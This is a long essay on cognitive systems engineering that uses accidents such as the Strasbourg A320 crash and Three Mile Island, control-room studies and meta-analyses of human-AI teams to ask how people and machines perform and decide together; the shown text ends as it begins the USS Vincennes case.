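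Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed the autothrottle, which controls engine power, will push the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back, unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the twenty pilots left out this step. When the researchers asked specifically about the autothrottle, three of the sixteen realised they had missed it. One of the four who answered correctly didn't know why the step was needed. The pilots only described the procedure, so the result shows a gap in their knowledge but not how many would have lost control of a real aborted takeoff.

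Later in the flight the researchers switched off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the pilots' main display was that some symbols disappeared. By the researchers' estimate, a few pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display.

Some pilots also entered a new target and then forgot to activate a mode that would make the aircraft follow it. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods suggest that the pilots were treating the computer like a human colleague, who would know to fly to a new altitude when given one. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the keyboard for entering targets and the buttons for activating these modes are in different places, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

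Sarter and Woods attribute the problems partly to gaps in pilots' understanding and partly to displays that make it hard to see what the automation is doing. A pilot who gets little feedback from the displays also has few chances to discover a mistaken belief. One participant told them afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (2000), a later simulator study, Sarter and Woods wrote that poor awareness of modes is "not simply a pilot problem". How well pilots understand the automation also depends heavily on the situation. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five surprising events. The share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19% for one event to 86% for another.

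### The descent into Strasbourg

On 20 January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. *Airbus A320-111*, a case history from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how the autopilot's controls may have contributed. Pilots could set a descent as either an angle or a vertical speed, using the same knob and display window for both and a button to switch between them. A 3.3-degree descent appeared as "-3.3", and a descent at 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33" because the display left off the last two zeros.

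The captain had briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet per minute, but the aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet per minute. It hit the mountain about 45 seconds later, after losing nearly 2,400 feet instead of about 600.

The Strasbourg accident is a probable but unproven case of mode confusion. The French commission of inquiry could not establish with certainty why the descent was so steep. It considered it "quite probable" that the crew either had the autopilot in the wrong mode or set the wrong value, and "very improbable" that the equipment malfunctioned (FAA, *Direct Causes of the Accident*, 2022).

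The crew had the information they needed in front of them. The active mode was labelled near the number and shown again on each pilot's main display, and the instruments also showed the steep descent. But a late change of approach had left them with a lot to do, and both were concentrating on lining up with the runway. They had never met before that day, spoke very little, and left out many of the required callouts and height checks. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system. Air Inter had decided against fitting one after trials in the 1970s produced too many false alarms. It had since begun buying the equipment for its A320s but had not yet installed any. The commission counted all of these among the reasons nobody corrected the descent.

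French authorities warned airlines within weeks about the risk of confusing the two modes, according to the FAA's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (2022). The display was a harder problem, because the mode determined whether the aircraft descended gently or steeply, yet the two settings differed in the window by little more than a decimal point. Hutchins later helped design an experimental autopilot interface on the principle that "important conceptual distinctions should be represented by salient perceptual distinctions", according to his UC San Diego page. The A320's display also distinguished the modes more clearly after the accident, and now shows a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300".

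## Control rooms and the joint cognitive system

On 28 March 1979, the water supply to the steam generators failed at one of the reactors at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened, as designed, to let some of it out. When the pressure fell, the valve stuck open, and the reactor kept losing cooling water for more than two hours.

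A lamp in the Three Mile Island control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed. The plant had installed the lamp after the same valve stuck open about a year earlier. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported in October 1979 that the operators relied on the lamp, believed the valve was shut and did not heed other signs that it was open.

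The operators then made the leak much more serious by cutting the flow of emergency cooling water. An emergency system had automatically started pumping in 1,000 gallons a minute, but the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system, and the operators had learned to worry about letting it fill up. They cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute, which left much of the core uncovered and severely damaged it. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if they had left the flow alone.

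The rest of the control room was little help to the operators. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and they could not silence the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off scale. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind. An operator had complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the company running the plant had changed nothing.

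The problem becomes visible only when someone compares what the operators needed to know with what the lamp was wired to show. An engineer who tested only the lamp would have found that it worked, since it correctly showed that the signal had been sent, and a psychologist who studied only the operators would have found that they read the lamp correctly and drew a natural conclusion. This doesn't clear the operators of every mistake, but it explains why engineers wanted to study operator and display together.

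Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer quoted in Perspicacity's *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’* (2017), pointed out that automatic systems eventually meet situations their designers did not foresee, and operators then have to work out what is wrong. He concluded that designers have to predict how operators will do this and present the information in a form that suits their approach. If the prediction is wrong, the operators may be worse off than they were with the old equipment.

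The accident made these ideas urgent, but Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, traces them partly to European research from the decade before. She also describes how Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen tried in 1981 to turn records of particular incidents into general knowledge. An analyst first puts reports, interviews and simulator recordings on a single timeline, then redescribes what people did in general terms, such as gathering information. The analyst then compares several cases to find patterns and states them without reference to any one plant. A designer can work in the other direction, using the general account to predict how operators will handle a new display, then watching real operators use it to test the prediction.

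### From intelligence to control

In their 1983 paper, Hollnagel and Woods defined a cognitive system as one that produces "intelligent action". Such a system must pursue goals, manipulate symbols, use knowledge of the world, and be able to view a problem in more than one way and to plan using knowledge of itself and its surroundings. In the passage that Perspicacity reproduces, they wrote that people obviously qualify, that machines potentially do, and that a man-machine system "regarded as a whole is definitely a cognitive system".

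The last claim is weaker than it looks. An operator alone already meets the definition, so the combination of operator and control panel might meet it only because it includes the operator. A person wearing a hat would meet it for the same reason. Showing that the combination is cognitive in some further way would require an example of planning or problem-solving that belongs to the combination and not just to the person.

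By 2005 they had redefined a cognitive system as one that can "modify its behaviour on the basis of experience" to achieve "anti-entropic ends", in the words Bade quotes. "Anti-entropic" here means keeping things in order when they would otherwise drift into disorder. Hollnagel says more plainly on a university web page that a cognitive system can control what it does. People, higher animals, organisations and some machines meet this standard.

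A joint cognitive system is two or more systems considered together, at least one of which is a cognitive system. Baxter explains that a person using a tool is a joint system, as are two people, but one person alone is not. The 2005 definition also treats rules as a kind of tool, according to Sanderson, so an operator following a written emergency procedure counts too.

The new definition is easier to meet because it no longer mentions symbols or knowledge, but for the same reason it gives less support to claims about a group mind. If "cognitive" means only "able to stay in control", someone can call a control room a cognitive system without believing that the room thinks. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and autonomous...*, describe the whole approach as "focused on control rather than cognition".

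### Where the system ends

Since joint systems can contain other joint systems, an analyst has to decide where to draw the boundary of the one being studied. According to Baxter, the boundary depends on the system's purpose and the focus of the analysis, and the analyst should state explicitly where it lies. Harris (2013), in *Distributed Cognition in Flight Operations*, reports that Hollnagel pictured the possible boundaries around an airliner as the layers of an onion.

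An analyst studying how a crew keeps an aircraft at the right speed during its approach may need to consider only the pilots, their instruments and the aircraft's controls. To study how two aircraft avoid each other, the analyst has to widen that boundary to include the other aircraft, the air traffic controller who may be keeping them apart, and the radar and radio.

The boundary of a joint cognitive system can also move when the work changes. In *Flight decks and free flight* (2007), Hollnagel considered plans for "free flight", in which pilots would take over some of the ground controllers' work. He argued that this would change which people and equipment had to work together to keep control. Researchers had concentrated on how free flight would affect the pilots, but he argued that they also needed to understand this wider change before predicting how well the pilots would perform.

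At Three Mile Island, the operators, the lamp and its wiring may be enough to explain why the operators thought the valve was shut, but explaining why nobody had prepared them for a stuck valve requires including organisations outside the control room. In September 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, and operators there had also interfered with the emergency water supply. Both the manufacturer and the federal regulator investigated. The President's Commission found that neither had told other plants what operators should do.

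### Four ways of being in control

Hollnagel and Woods describe control as a cycle. Events change what an operator understands about the process, this understanding guides the operator's next action, and the action produces new events. Operators also go looking for information, so what they already believe affects what they find out next. At Three Mile Island the operators saw the level in the pressurizer rise, took it to mean there was too much water, and reduced the flow to a reactor that was losing water. Because the level was a poor guide to how much water covered the core, watching it did not help them discover their mistake.

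Hollnagel distinguished four modes of control, which differ mainly in how far ahead people plan. Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues explain them with control-room examples in *Testing Hollnagel’s Contextual Control Model*. A hypothetical night shift could include all four modes.

An operator comes on duty knowing that a pump is due for maintenance at four in the morning. The operator works out which jobs need that pump, when to start the spare, and what to do if the spare fails. This is strategic control, in which the operator considers long-term goals and the side effects of each step. At four o'clock the operator follows the written procedure for changing pumps. This is tactical control, in which the operator follows a short plan based on familiar rules.

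The spare then starts to vibrate and several alarms sound. The operator doesn't recognise the pattern, so they deal with the loudest alarm first and try a remedy that has worked before. This is opportunistic control, in which whatever is most noticeable largely determines what the operator does next. People sometimes work this way on purpose, to explore an unfamiliar problem. If the remedy fails and more alarms sound, the operator may start pressing buttons without a plan. This is scrambled control, in which people make the most errors.

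The control mode depends heavily on how much time the operator feels there is. A wrong action wastes time and can lead to panic, while a successful one makes the situation feel less urgent and lets the operator start planning again. The mode also depends on how fast the process is changing, how skilled the operator is, how much help is available and how clear the displays are. The same person might stay in tactical control in a well-designed room and lose it in a bad one, so it makes sense to treat the mode as a feature of the joint system and not just of the operator's character.

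Stanton and colleagues tested the model with 24 teams of four, who spent about an hour running a simulated gas network. Each person managed the supply to one area, and the team did best when its members coordinated their changes. A researcher watched the recordings and assigned each minute to one of the four modes. If Hollnagel was right, teams would usually move one step at a time, for example from tactical to opportunistic and then to scrambled. Of the 280 changes of mode in the published table, only five skipped a step.

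This is weaker support than it seems, because the modes form a scale from most to least planned, and an observer who sees a team's behaviour change gradually will record mostly single steps anyway. A second researcher coded only three of the 24 recordings, and the two sets of codes correlated at 0.79. The researchers therefore ranked the minutes similarly, but they may not always have chosen the same mode. The recordings also provide little evidence about the strategic mode, which teams left 19 times and returned to only five times.

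The finding about where people sat may be more useful to a designer. Teams in the same room spent more time in tactical control. Teams in separate rooms, linked by video and telephone, spent more time in scrambled control when they used a realistic three-dimensional display of the network. However, about three quarters of the participants were students, and they had only an hour's training, so experienced staff might cope better with being apart.

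### What the procedures left out

Field studies show how experienced staff keep control on an ordinary day. In a talk at George Mason University's Krasnow Institute, Emilie Roth described a study she did with Randall Mumaw and two colleagues at two Canadian nuclear plants. One plant had an older control room with almost entirely hard-wired instruments, and the other used computers somewhat more. The researchers observed and interviewed operators during normal operation, which people commonly assumed was a calm time when the main difficulty was staying alert.

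Mumaw, Roth and their colleagues found that operators had difficulty picking out the few changes that mattered, because so much was changing even when the plant was running normally. The operators had invented ways to make this easier. An operator who wanted to keep an eye on one chart recorder might leave its door open so that it stood out in a row of closed ones. Operators also changed the settings of some alarms, which were designed as warnings, to use them as reminders, for example that a tank had reached a certain level.

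The researchers later went to a third plant, which had more automation and more computer displays. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* reports on about 88 hours of observing eleven operators, who managed their workload to keep it within what they could handle. The study also suggests that computer-based control rooms require operators to know more about the interface. An operator can pull open a recorder's door without training, but can't bring up the right screen without knowing that it exists and how to find it.

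Procedures organise work but can also add to it. In another field study, Carvalho (2005) found that nuclear operators needed skill to carry out procedures while managing the conflicts, gaps and time problems those procedures caused.

In a 1992 study, the sociologists Christian Heath and Paul Luff found comparable habits in the control room of London Underground's Bakerloo line. A line controller managed the trains, and an information assistant sitting nearby made announcements to passengers. When the controller called a driver about a delay, the assistant often overheard the call and started preparing an announcement without being asked. Controllers also talked through timetable changes aloud, to no one in particular, which let colleagues keep up.

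Staff can do this only while they can hear one another. A manager who looked at their official duties might reasonably assume the two jobs were separate, and give everyone a headset or move the assistant to another office. The controller would then have to stop and explain each delay, probably when there was least time.

These studies are strong evidence that such habits exist and that staff find them useful, but much weaker evidence that the habits prevent accidents, because the researchers could not compare the same room with and without them. The habits may also introduce errors, since an operator who changes an alarm setting may forget to change it back. The observations do not require any particular theory, and Heath and Luff were studying how people coordinate their work through talk and gesture.

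### Following the information or watching for loss of control

Hutchins follows representational states through a workplace. In *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, he argues that designers affect how well a flight deck works by changing how information moves around it. The engineers start instead from the process that people are trying to manage, and ask whether those people are keeping it within safe limits.

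The two methods would lead to different questions about the lamp. Someone using Hutchins's method would trace the lamp's signal back along its wires and find that it came from the command to the valve, not from the valve itself, which locates the fault exactly. An engineer would ask why the system took more than two hours to recover from one false belief, and would look at the alarms, the training, the emergency procedure and the hidden indicators. Information can pass through a system perfectly while the people in it lose control, because it arrives too late or nobody knows how to respond. People can also stay in control despite a copying mistake, as when a navigation team notices a bad bearing.

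Hutchins denied that navigation tools amplify the mind, whereas Hollnagel and Woods wanted tools to be amplifiers. In passages quoted by Bade, Hollnagel and Woods contrast a tool that extends the operator's own abilities with one that "serves as an interpreter" between the operator and the process. People who depend on an interpreter may come to understand the display but not the plant behind it. The disagreement with Hutchins is partly verbal, since a tool can increase someone's control over a process by giving them an easier task. Nobody can look into a running reactor, so its operators will always depend on such tools to some extent.

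The approaches combine easily. Harris treats the airliner as a joint cognitive system and uses Hutchins's study of the speed bugs to explain how it works. In one of his examples, the weather radar shows a storm ahead and the first officer begins planning a new route. The captain sees this and realises, before the first officer says anything, that they will have to turn. A follower of Hutchins would trace how news of the storm reached the captain, while an engineer would ask whether the aircraft turned in time.

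### Can an analyst's boundary mark out an agent?

If researchers can draw the boundary of a joint system wherever it suits their question, it is hard to see how that boundary could mark out a real agent. A pilot belongs to one joint system with the aircraft, a larger one with air traffic control, and a still larger one with the airline and its regulators. If each of these were an agent, a researcher could apparently create a new one by asking a new question. A person, by contrast, seems to remain one agent whether a doctor is studying their whole body or only their knee.

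The engineers can accept this, because they only need a useful boundary. The Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 2* (2022) states that system boundaries are arbitrary and depend on what someone plans to study. "Arbitrary" is slightly too strong, because a boundary can be wrong for the question being studied. Anyone who studies how aircraft stay apart but leaves out the controllers will get a bad answer. But a boundary can be right for a question without enclosing an agent, just as a river's drainage basin is the right unit for studying floods.

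The engineers' use of the word "agent" should be read in the same way. *A socio-technical analysis of functional properties in a joint cognitive system*, a study of the cockpit of a DC-9 airliner, drops the usual distinction between agents and the media they use, and counts aircraft systems and artefacts as agents. This may be a good way to find out how a delay in one place causes problems in another, but it does not imply that an instrument such as an altimeter has intentions.

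Perspicacity describes the joint system as "an adapting organism with a life of its own". Hollnagel writes more cautiously that it makes practical sense to describe cognitive systems as if they had goals. He and Woods also allowed organisations to have purposes, which would be a better starting point for an argument about agency, because an organisation might keep its purpose while its staff and observers change. The boundary rule does not settle whether an organisation of people and machines meets the conditions for group agency.

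### AI as a second cognitive agent

Hollnagel and Woods allowed in 1983 that a machine could be a cognitive system, and recent writers have applied this idea to AI. In *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, Xu (2025) contrasts older machines, which wait for instructions and follow fixed rules, with AI systems that can learn, adapt and start actions themselves. AI systems can also monitor users' behaviour and try to infer what users intend. Xu therefore treats them as potential collaborators in a "human-AI joint cognitive ecosystem", in which people and AI systems share tasks and awareness of the situation.

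When an AI assistant joins a control room, it and the operators have to keep track of each other. The lamp at Three Mile Island had no model of the operators. An AI assistant in the same room might notice that nobody had looked at the pressure for ten minutes and point this out. It might also wrongly infer that the operators already knew about the leak and omit it from its summary. The operators would then need to understand what the assistant assumed they knew, as well as the state of the plant.

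Xu cites critics who worry that talk of human-AI teams will lead designers to give up human control. He answers that people must keep the leading role and make the final decisions. This leaves open what people will know when they decide. An assistant that collects the readings, selects the important ones and recommends an action is an interpreter in Hollnagel and Woods's sense. The operators at Three Mile Island had the authority to close a backup valve at any time, but they believed they had no reason to. Final authority is much more useful to someone who can check the machine's account against separate evidence. Roth, Bennett and Woods studied a similar difficulty in the 1980s, with technicians who used a fault-finding program.

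The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) set up a group to study joint human-machine systems. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2024) gives machine learning and AI as the reason. The group has drafted guidance to help educate the federation's members.

Lundberg and Johansson describe this kind of work in detail by charting an episode over time and marking the points at which someone or something can receive information, make a decision or affect the process. If two aircraft need the same runway, for example, the chart can show whether a controller sees the conflict in time to act on it. Their method is meant for control rooms with several automated systems that may not exchange information, where the operator may be acting on the same process as one of them.

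## Experiments on people and machines deciding together

Observers in a control room can describe how operators use their displays, but they can't rerun the same shift without the displays. Experimenters can come close by giving one group of people a task, giving another group the same task with a machine's help, running the machine by itself, and comparing the scores. Cognitive systems engineers have argued since the 1980s that the separate scores aren't enough to predict the joint one. On this view, a hospital choosing a diagnostic program needs to know more than how good the program and its doctors are separately.

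### Checking a machine's answers

In 1985 Woods considered the expert systems of the time, programs meant to match a human specialist. Typically the program asked the user for data and gave a diagnosis, which the user accepted or overrode. Developers judged the program by whether its answers were usually right. Woods pointed out that this left the user to spot the wrong ones, and that researchers knew very little about how well people could do that. He thought the user and program together were unlikely to do better than the program alone and might do worse.

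In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians who used an expert system to find faults in equipment. Its designers expected the technicians mainly to gather data for the program. But the technicians kept running into situations the program could not handle, and they needed their own knowledge of the equipment to continue.

Woods had also suggested using signal detection theory to measure how well people filter a machine's answers. One number describes how well a person can tell the machine's right answers from its wrong ones, and another describes how much evidence the person needs before accepting or rejecting an answer. A hospital that only warns its staff to be suspicious of the computer changes just the second number. The staff will reject more wrong answers, but also more right ones, unless something helps them tell the two apart.

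Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking other evidence. In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for it in a simulated flight task. They gave some of the student participants a computer that monitored the gauges and was very reliable but not perfect. The students without the computer did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that it failed to flag (errors of omission) and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it (errors of commission). Mosier and other colleagues had reported similar errors by airline pilots a year earlier. Unlike mode confusion, automation bias can affect a pilot who fully understands what the automation is doing.

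Experts in other fields make the same kind of error. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The same paper cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua of recruiters assessing résumés. Recruiters with a high-quality AI read the résumés less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one. Joint performance is harder to predict from the parts in the recruiters' case, because improving one part made the whole worse.

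### What 106 experiments found

A single experiment may turn on an odd task or an unusual group of people. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, therefore pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and between them they supplied 370 comparisons. To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers used a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly:

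g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores are spread. On a test where it is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means the combination scored 5 points higher.

The combinations did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). On average, AI helped people, but an organisation that cared only about the score would have done better to use the stronger of the two alone. The second comparison is slightly biased against the combinations, because the higher of two measured scores is sometimes higher by luck. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall effect.

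When people had to choose between fixed options, such as whether a review was genuine, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.19). The gain on creative tasks was based on only 34 comparisons and could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in that a person can hand over to the AI. In most of the deciding tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

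### Why averaging the parts does not work

The best predictor in the 2024 analysis was which partner did better alone. Where the people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, show the pattern. The experiment used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for both:

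| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

No weighted average of 81 and 73 can reach 90, so the result must also depend on how well people decide whom to believe when they and the AI disagree. For a rough estimate, suppose that people and the AI make their mistakes independently, and that the person always ends up with one of the two answers. On the bird task, both would be right on about 59% of the pictures (0.81 × 0.73) and exactly one would be right on about 36%. To reach 90% overall, people would have had to pick the right answer in about 86% of those disagreements. If they had always trusted themselves, they would have been right in only 61% of them.

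For the hotel reviews, the same assumptions imply that the person and the AI were both right in about 40% of cases and that exactly one was right in 48%. To reach 69% accuracy together, people must have chosen correctly in about 60% of the disagreements. Always siding with the AI would have made them right in 69% of the disagreements. These percentages are only illustrative, because real mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. A blurred picture, for example, is hard for everyone. But they show that the pair's performance depends largely on how often people choose correctly when they and the AI disagree, which can't be worked out from their separate scores.

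Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. That is plausible, and it would make joint performance partly predictable. It is also uncomfortable, because as AI improves, the person will more often be the weaker partner, like the people judging hotel reviews, and so would be less able to tell when to rely on their own judgment.

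### The same question with generative AI

Most of the AI in those experiments was an older kind that produced a label or a score. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. AI agents did nearly all the work, from searching the literature to extracting the numbers. By 26 October 2026 the dataset contained 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and it grows as journals publish new ones. An auditing agent built on another company's models rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It found no wrong averages or sample sizes, but it disagreed with 17% of the decisions about which papers to include, in cases where it could not get the full text.

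As before, combinations of people and machines did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Without the most unusual experiments, the second figure shrinks to −0.20. The first may be too high, because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI by itself. The rest can show that AI helped people, but not whether the people added anything to the AI. This is a serious gap if the person is there to improve on the machine. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, and because peer review takes time, many of the experiments probably used models well behind those available in late 2026.

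Combinations of people and AI also seemed to do better when each handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that planned such a division in advance, too few to draw a conclusion from. The newer evidence is only suggestive, because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways, and the researchers tested many features without adjusting for the number of tests. It agrees with Woods's 1985 argument that a user who solves the whole problem again to check the machine is a redundant part, and that a pair with different knowledge could do better than either alone.

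### Nurses with good and bad predictions

A hospital can't use a pooled average to predict what will happen when the machine is wrong. In 2025 Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods published an experiment on this problem in *npj Digital Medicine*, and they explain it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, who each reviewed ten real past cases from intensive care and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. Good ratings were high for patients who later needed emergency attention and low for the others.

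The participants worked under four conditions:

- with no AI
- with the AI's percentage estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data in the patient's record
- with both the estimate and the annotations

In every condition, participants could see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, so they could always check the AI. The researchers deliberately included cases where the algorithm performed well, moderately or badly.

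When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than they did without it. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. A fall of more than 100% is possible if the measure is the gap between a participant's average ratings for emergencies and for other patients. Suppose the ratings without AI average 7 for emergencies and 4 for the rest, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% fall closes it, and a 120% fall reverses it, leaving the participant slightly more worried about the patients who are safe.

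Judged only by their separate scores, the nurses and the algorithm would have looked like good partners, because nurses working without AI easily handled some of the cases on which the algorithm did poorly. But when those same cases came with a misleading prediction, the nurses got them wrong. AI Frontiers reports that the participants did not reliably recognise whether a prediction was right, and the researchers do not think the participants had stopped trying or had knowingly left the decision to the machine.

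Annotations made little difference when participants also saw the prediction. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the display showed the prediction as a solid red bar, and Rayo said its presence "swept everything else away". This casts doubt on the common hope that people will easily catch a machine's mistakes if it shows its evidence.

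Morey and his colleagues call their method Joint Activity Testing, and they insist on reporting good and bad predictions separately because an average can hide the harm done by bad ones. In an invented example, nurses' ratings improve by 60% when a program's prediction is good and worsen by 110% when it is bad. If 95 out of 100 predictions are good, the average change is 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 110, a gain of about 52%. A hospital that looked only at this average would buy the program without learning that its nurses could no longer tell who was in danger in the other five cases. With these figures, the average would be positive for any program whose predictions were good more than about 65% of the time.

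The experiment doesn't show how often such failures would happen in a hospital, because the researchers chose the cases to cover a range of machine performance. Nearly all the participants were students. The analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience, but the dozen licensed nurses who took part were too few to say much about experienced staff. The participants also worked from records, whereas a nurse on a ward could look at the patient, and a colleague might disagree with the red bar. Navigation teams caught most of their errors through this kind of overlapping knowledge, which a test of one person with one screen leaves out.

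Keeping the person may also be worthwhile even when the pair performs poorly on average. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things an overseer might achieve: taking over when the machine fails, catching its errors, and making the pair better than either alone. A pair could fail at the third and still be worth having if the few errors the person catches would otherwise have killed someone. Experimenters need to count serious errors separately to find this out.

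### Practice and feedback

Most experiments study people who are new to the machine. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis to see what chance participants had to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice beforehand. Only ten of the 74 studies gave any participants feedback afterwards on which of their answers were right.

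Without that feedback, someone who wrongly overrides the AI has the same experience as someone who rightly overrides it, so it is hard to see how anyone could learn when to trust it. Berger and colleagues found that human-AI combinations tended to do slightly worse than the better partner in studies without feedback (g = −0.17) and slightly better in studies with it (g = 0.12), though either effect could be zero. The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a clear loss without feedback (g = −0.31) and a gain with it (g = 0.30). People may need to see a few times whether the explained answer was right before they can tell a good explanation from one that merely sounds good.

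This evidence is promising but limited. The gain is based on 24 comparisons, and no study assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data for three studies, and in those they found that people moved towards a better-performing AI over time, but only when people had useful signals to learn from.

People's own impressions are a poor substitute for feedback. In a 2025 study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster, according to AI Frontiers. Coding tools have since improved so much that the slowdown is probably out of date, but the developers' misjudgement is still a good reason to measure how a human-machine pair performs instead of asking the person.

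Real operators may use the same equipment for years, which gives them time to learn where it fails, as the nuclear operators did when they turned alarms into reminders. They may also lose the skill they need to check it. An experiment of 30 cases can't show either effect, or a team reorganising itself as the navigators did when their gyrocompass failed. Sanderson describes a method that keeps more of the real setting, the "staged world", in which experienced practitioners handle a simulation of a rare and difficult situation. In one example, paramedics treated two simulated gunshot victims while a researcher played their less-qualified partner. The paramedics had to notice that the patient who seemed better was in more immediate danger, and then decide which patient to leave to the partner. Researchers can use a staged world to see how practitioners adapt within an episode, but not how a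 crew changes over a year.

### Supervising agents

An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, so its supervisor has much more to check than someone reviewing a single prediction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's next step stop paying attention to what they approve. They also cite research finding that experienced developers who supervise coding agents tended to treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts are hard to give up because they save a lot of time and usually work.

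Mitchell and colleagues present an argument, not an experiment. Their claim that overseeing agents weakens people's ability to oversee them fits older findings on automation bias, but a direct test would have to follow the same supervisors for months and compare them with people doing the work themselves. Such evidence is scarce, at least in nursing. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review from November 2026, found 13 reports of systems that met its definition of agentic AI, and only two of those reports evaluated nurses working with the AI in live care.

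### When the parts have no separate scores

Some combinations can't be tested in a three-way comparison. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN, a hospital warning system that calculates hourly risk scores from nurses' behaviour. Nurses check more often on a patient whose condition worries them, and the program uses the timing and frequency of these checks to alert the rest of the care team. CONCERN has no "AI alone" score, because without the nurses the program has no data. Researchers tested it in a trial that randomly assigned whole groups of patients to have the system or not. A trial like this can show whether patients do better with the system, but not how much of any benefit comes from the program and how much from the nurses.

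The arrangement could also undermine itself if nurses began to use the score to decide whom to check, because the program would then partly be measuring its own influence. Tests on old records could not reveal this, since the nurses in those records had never seen a score.

The ship's navigation team is a similar case, since nobody could meaningfully score the chart's performance on its own. The 2024 meta-analysis included only tasks that people and machines could each do alone, so its average covers the combinations where the case for treating the pair as one unit is weakest.

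### Joint performance and agency

Even so, the experiments support most of the engineers' claims. They show that researchers have to test a person and a machine together to know how well they perform as a pair. The same AI accuracy went with a gain in the bird task and a loss in the hotel review task, and nurses who could handle a case alone failed to handle it when they were shown a bad prediction.

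The performance belongs to the combination, but this is not good evidence for a joint agent, because many things have properties that their parts lack. Bronze is harder than copper or tin, and its hardness can't be worked out by averaging theirs, yet it is not an agent. The losses also weaken the case for a joint agent. Person and program were connected in the same way in both tasks, so if a score of 90% on the birds suggested that they had merged into a single thinker, it is unclear what the 69% on the hotel reviews would suggest.

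The experimenters also set the goal in all these studies by deciding what counted as a right answer. They could have calculated the same scores whether or not the pair had any aim of its own.

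## The USS Vincennes in 1988: records and recollections

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14, a fighter flown by Iran's air force.

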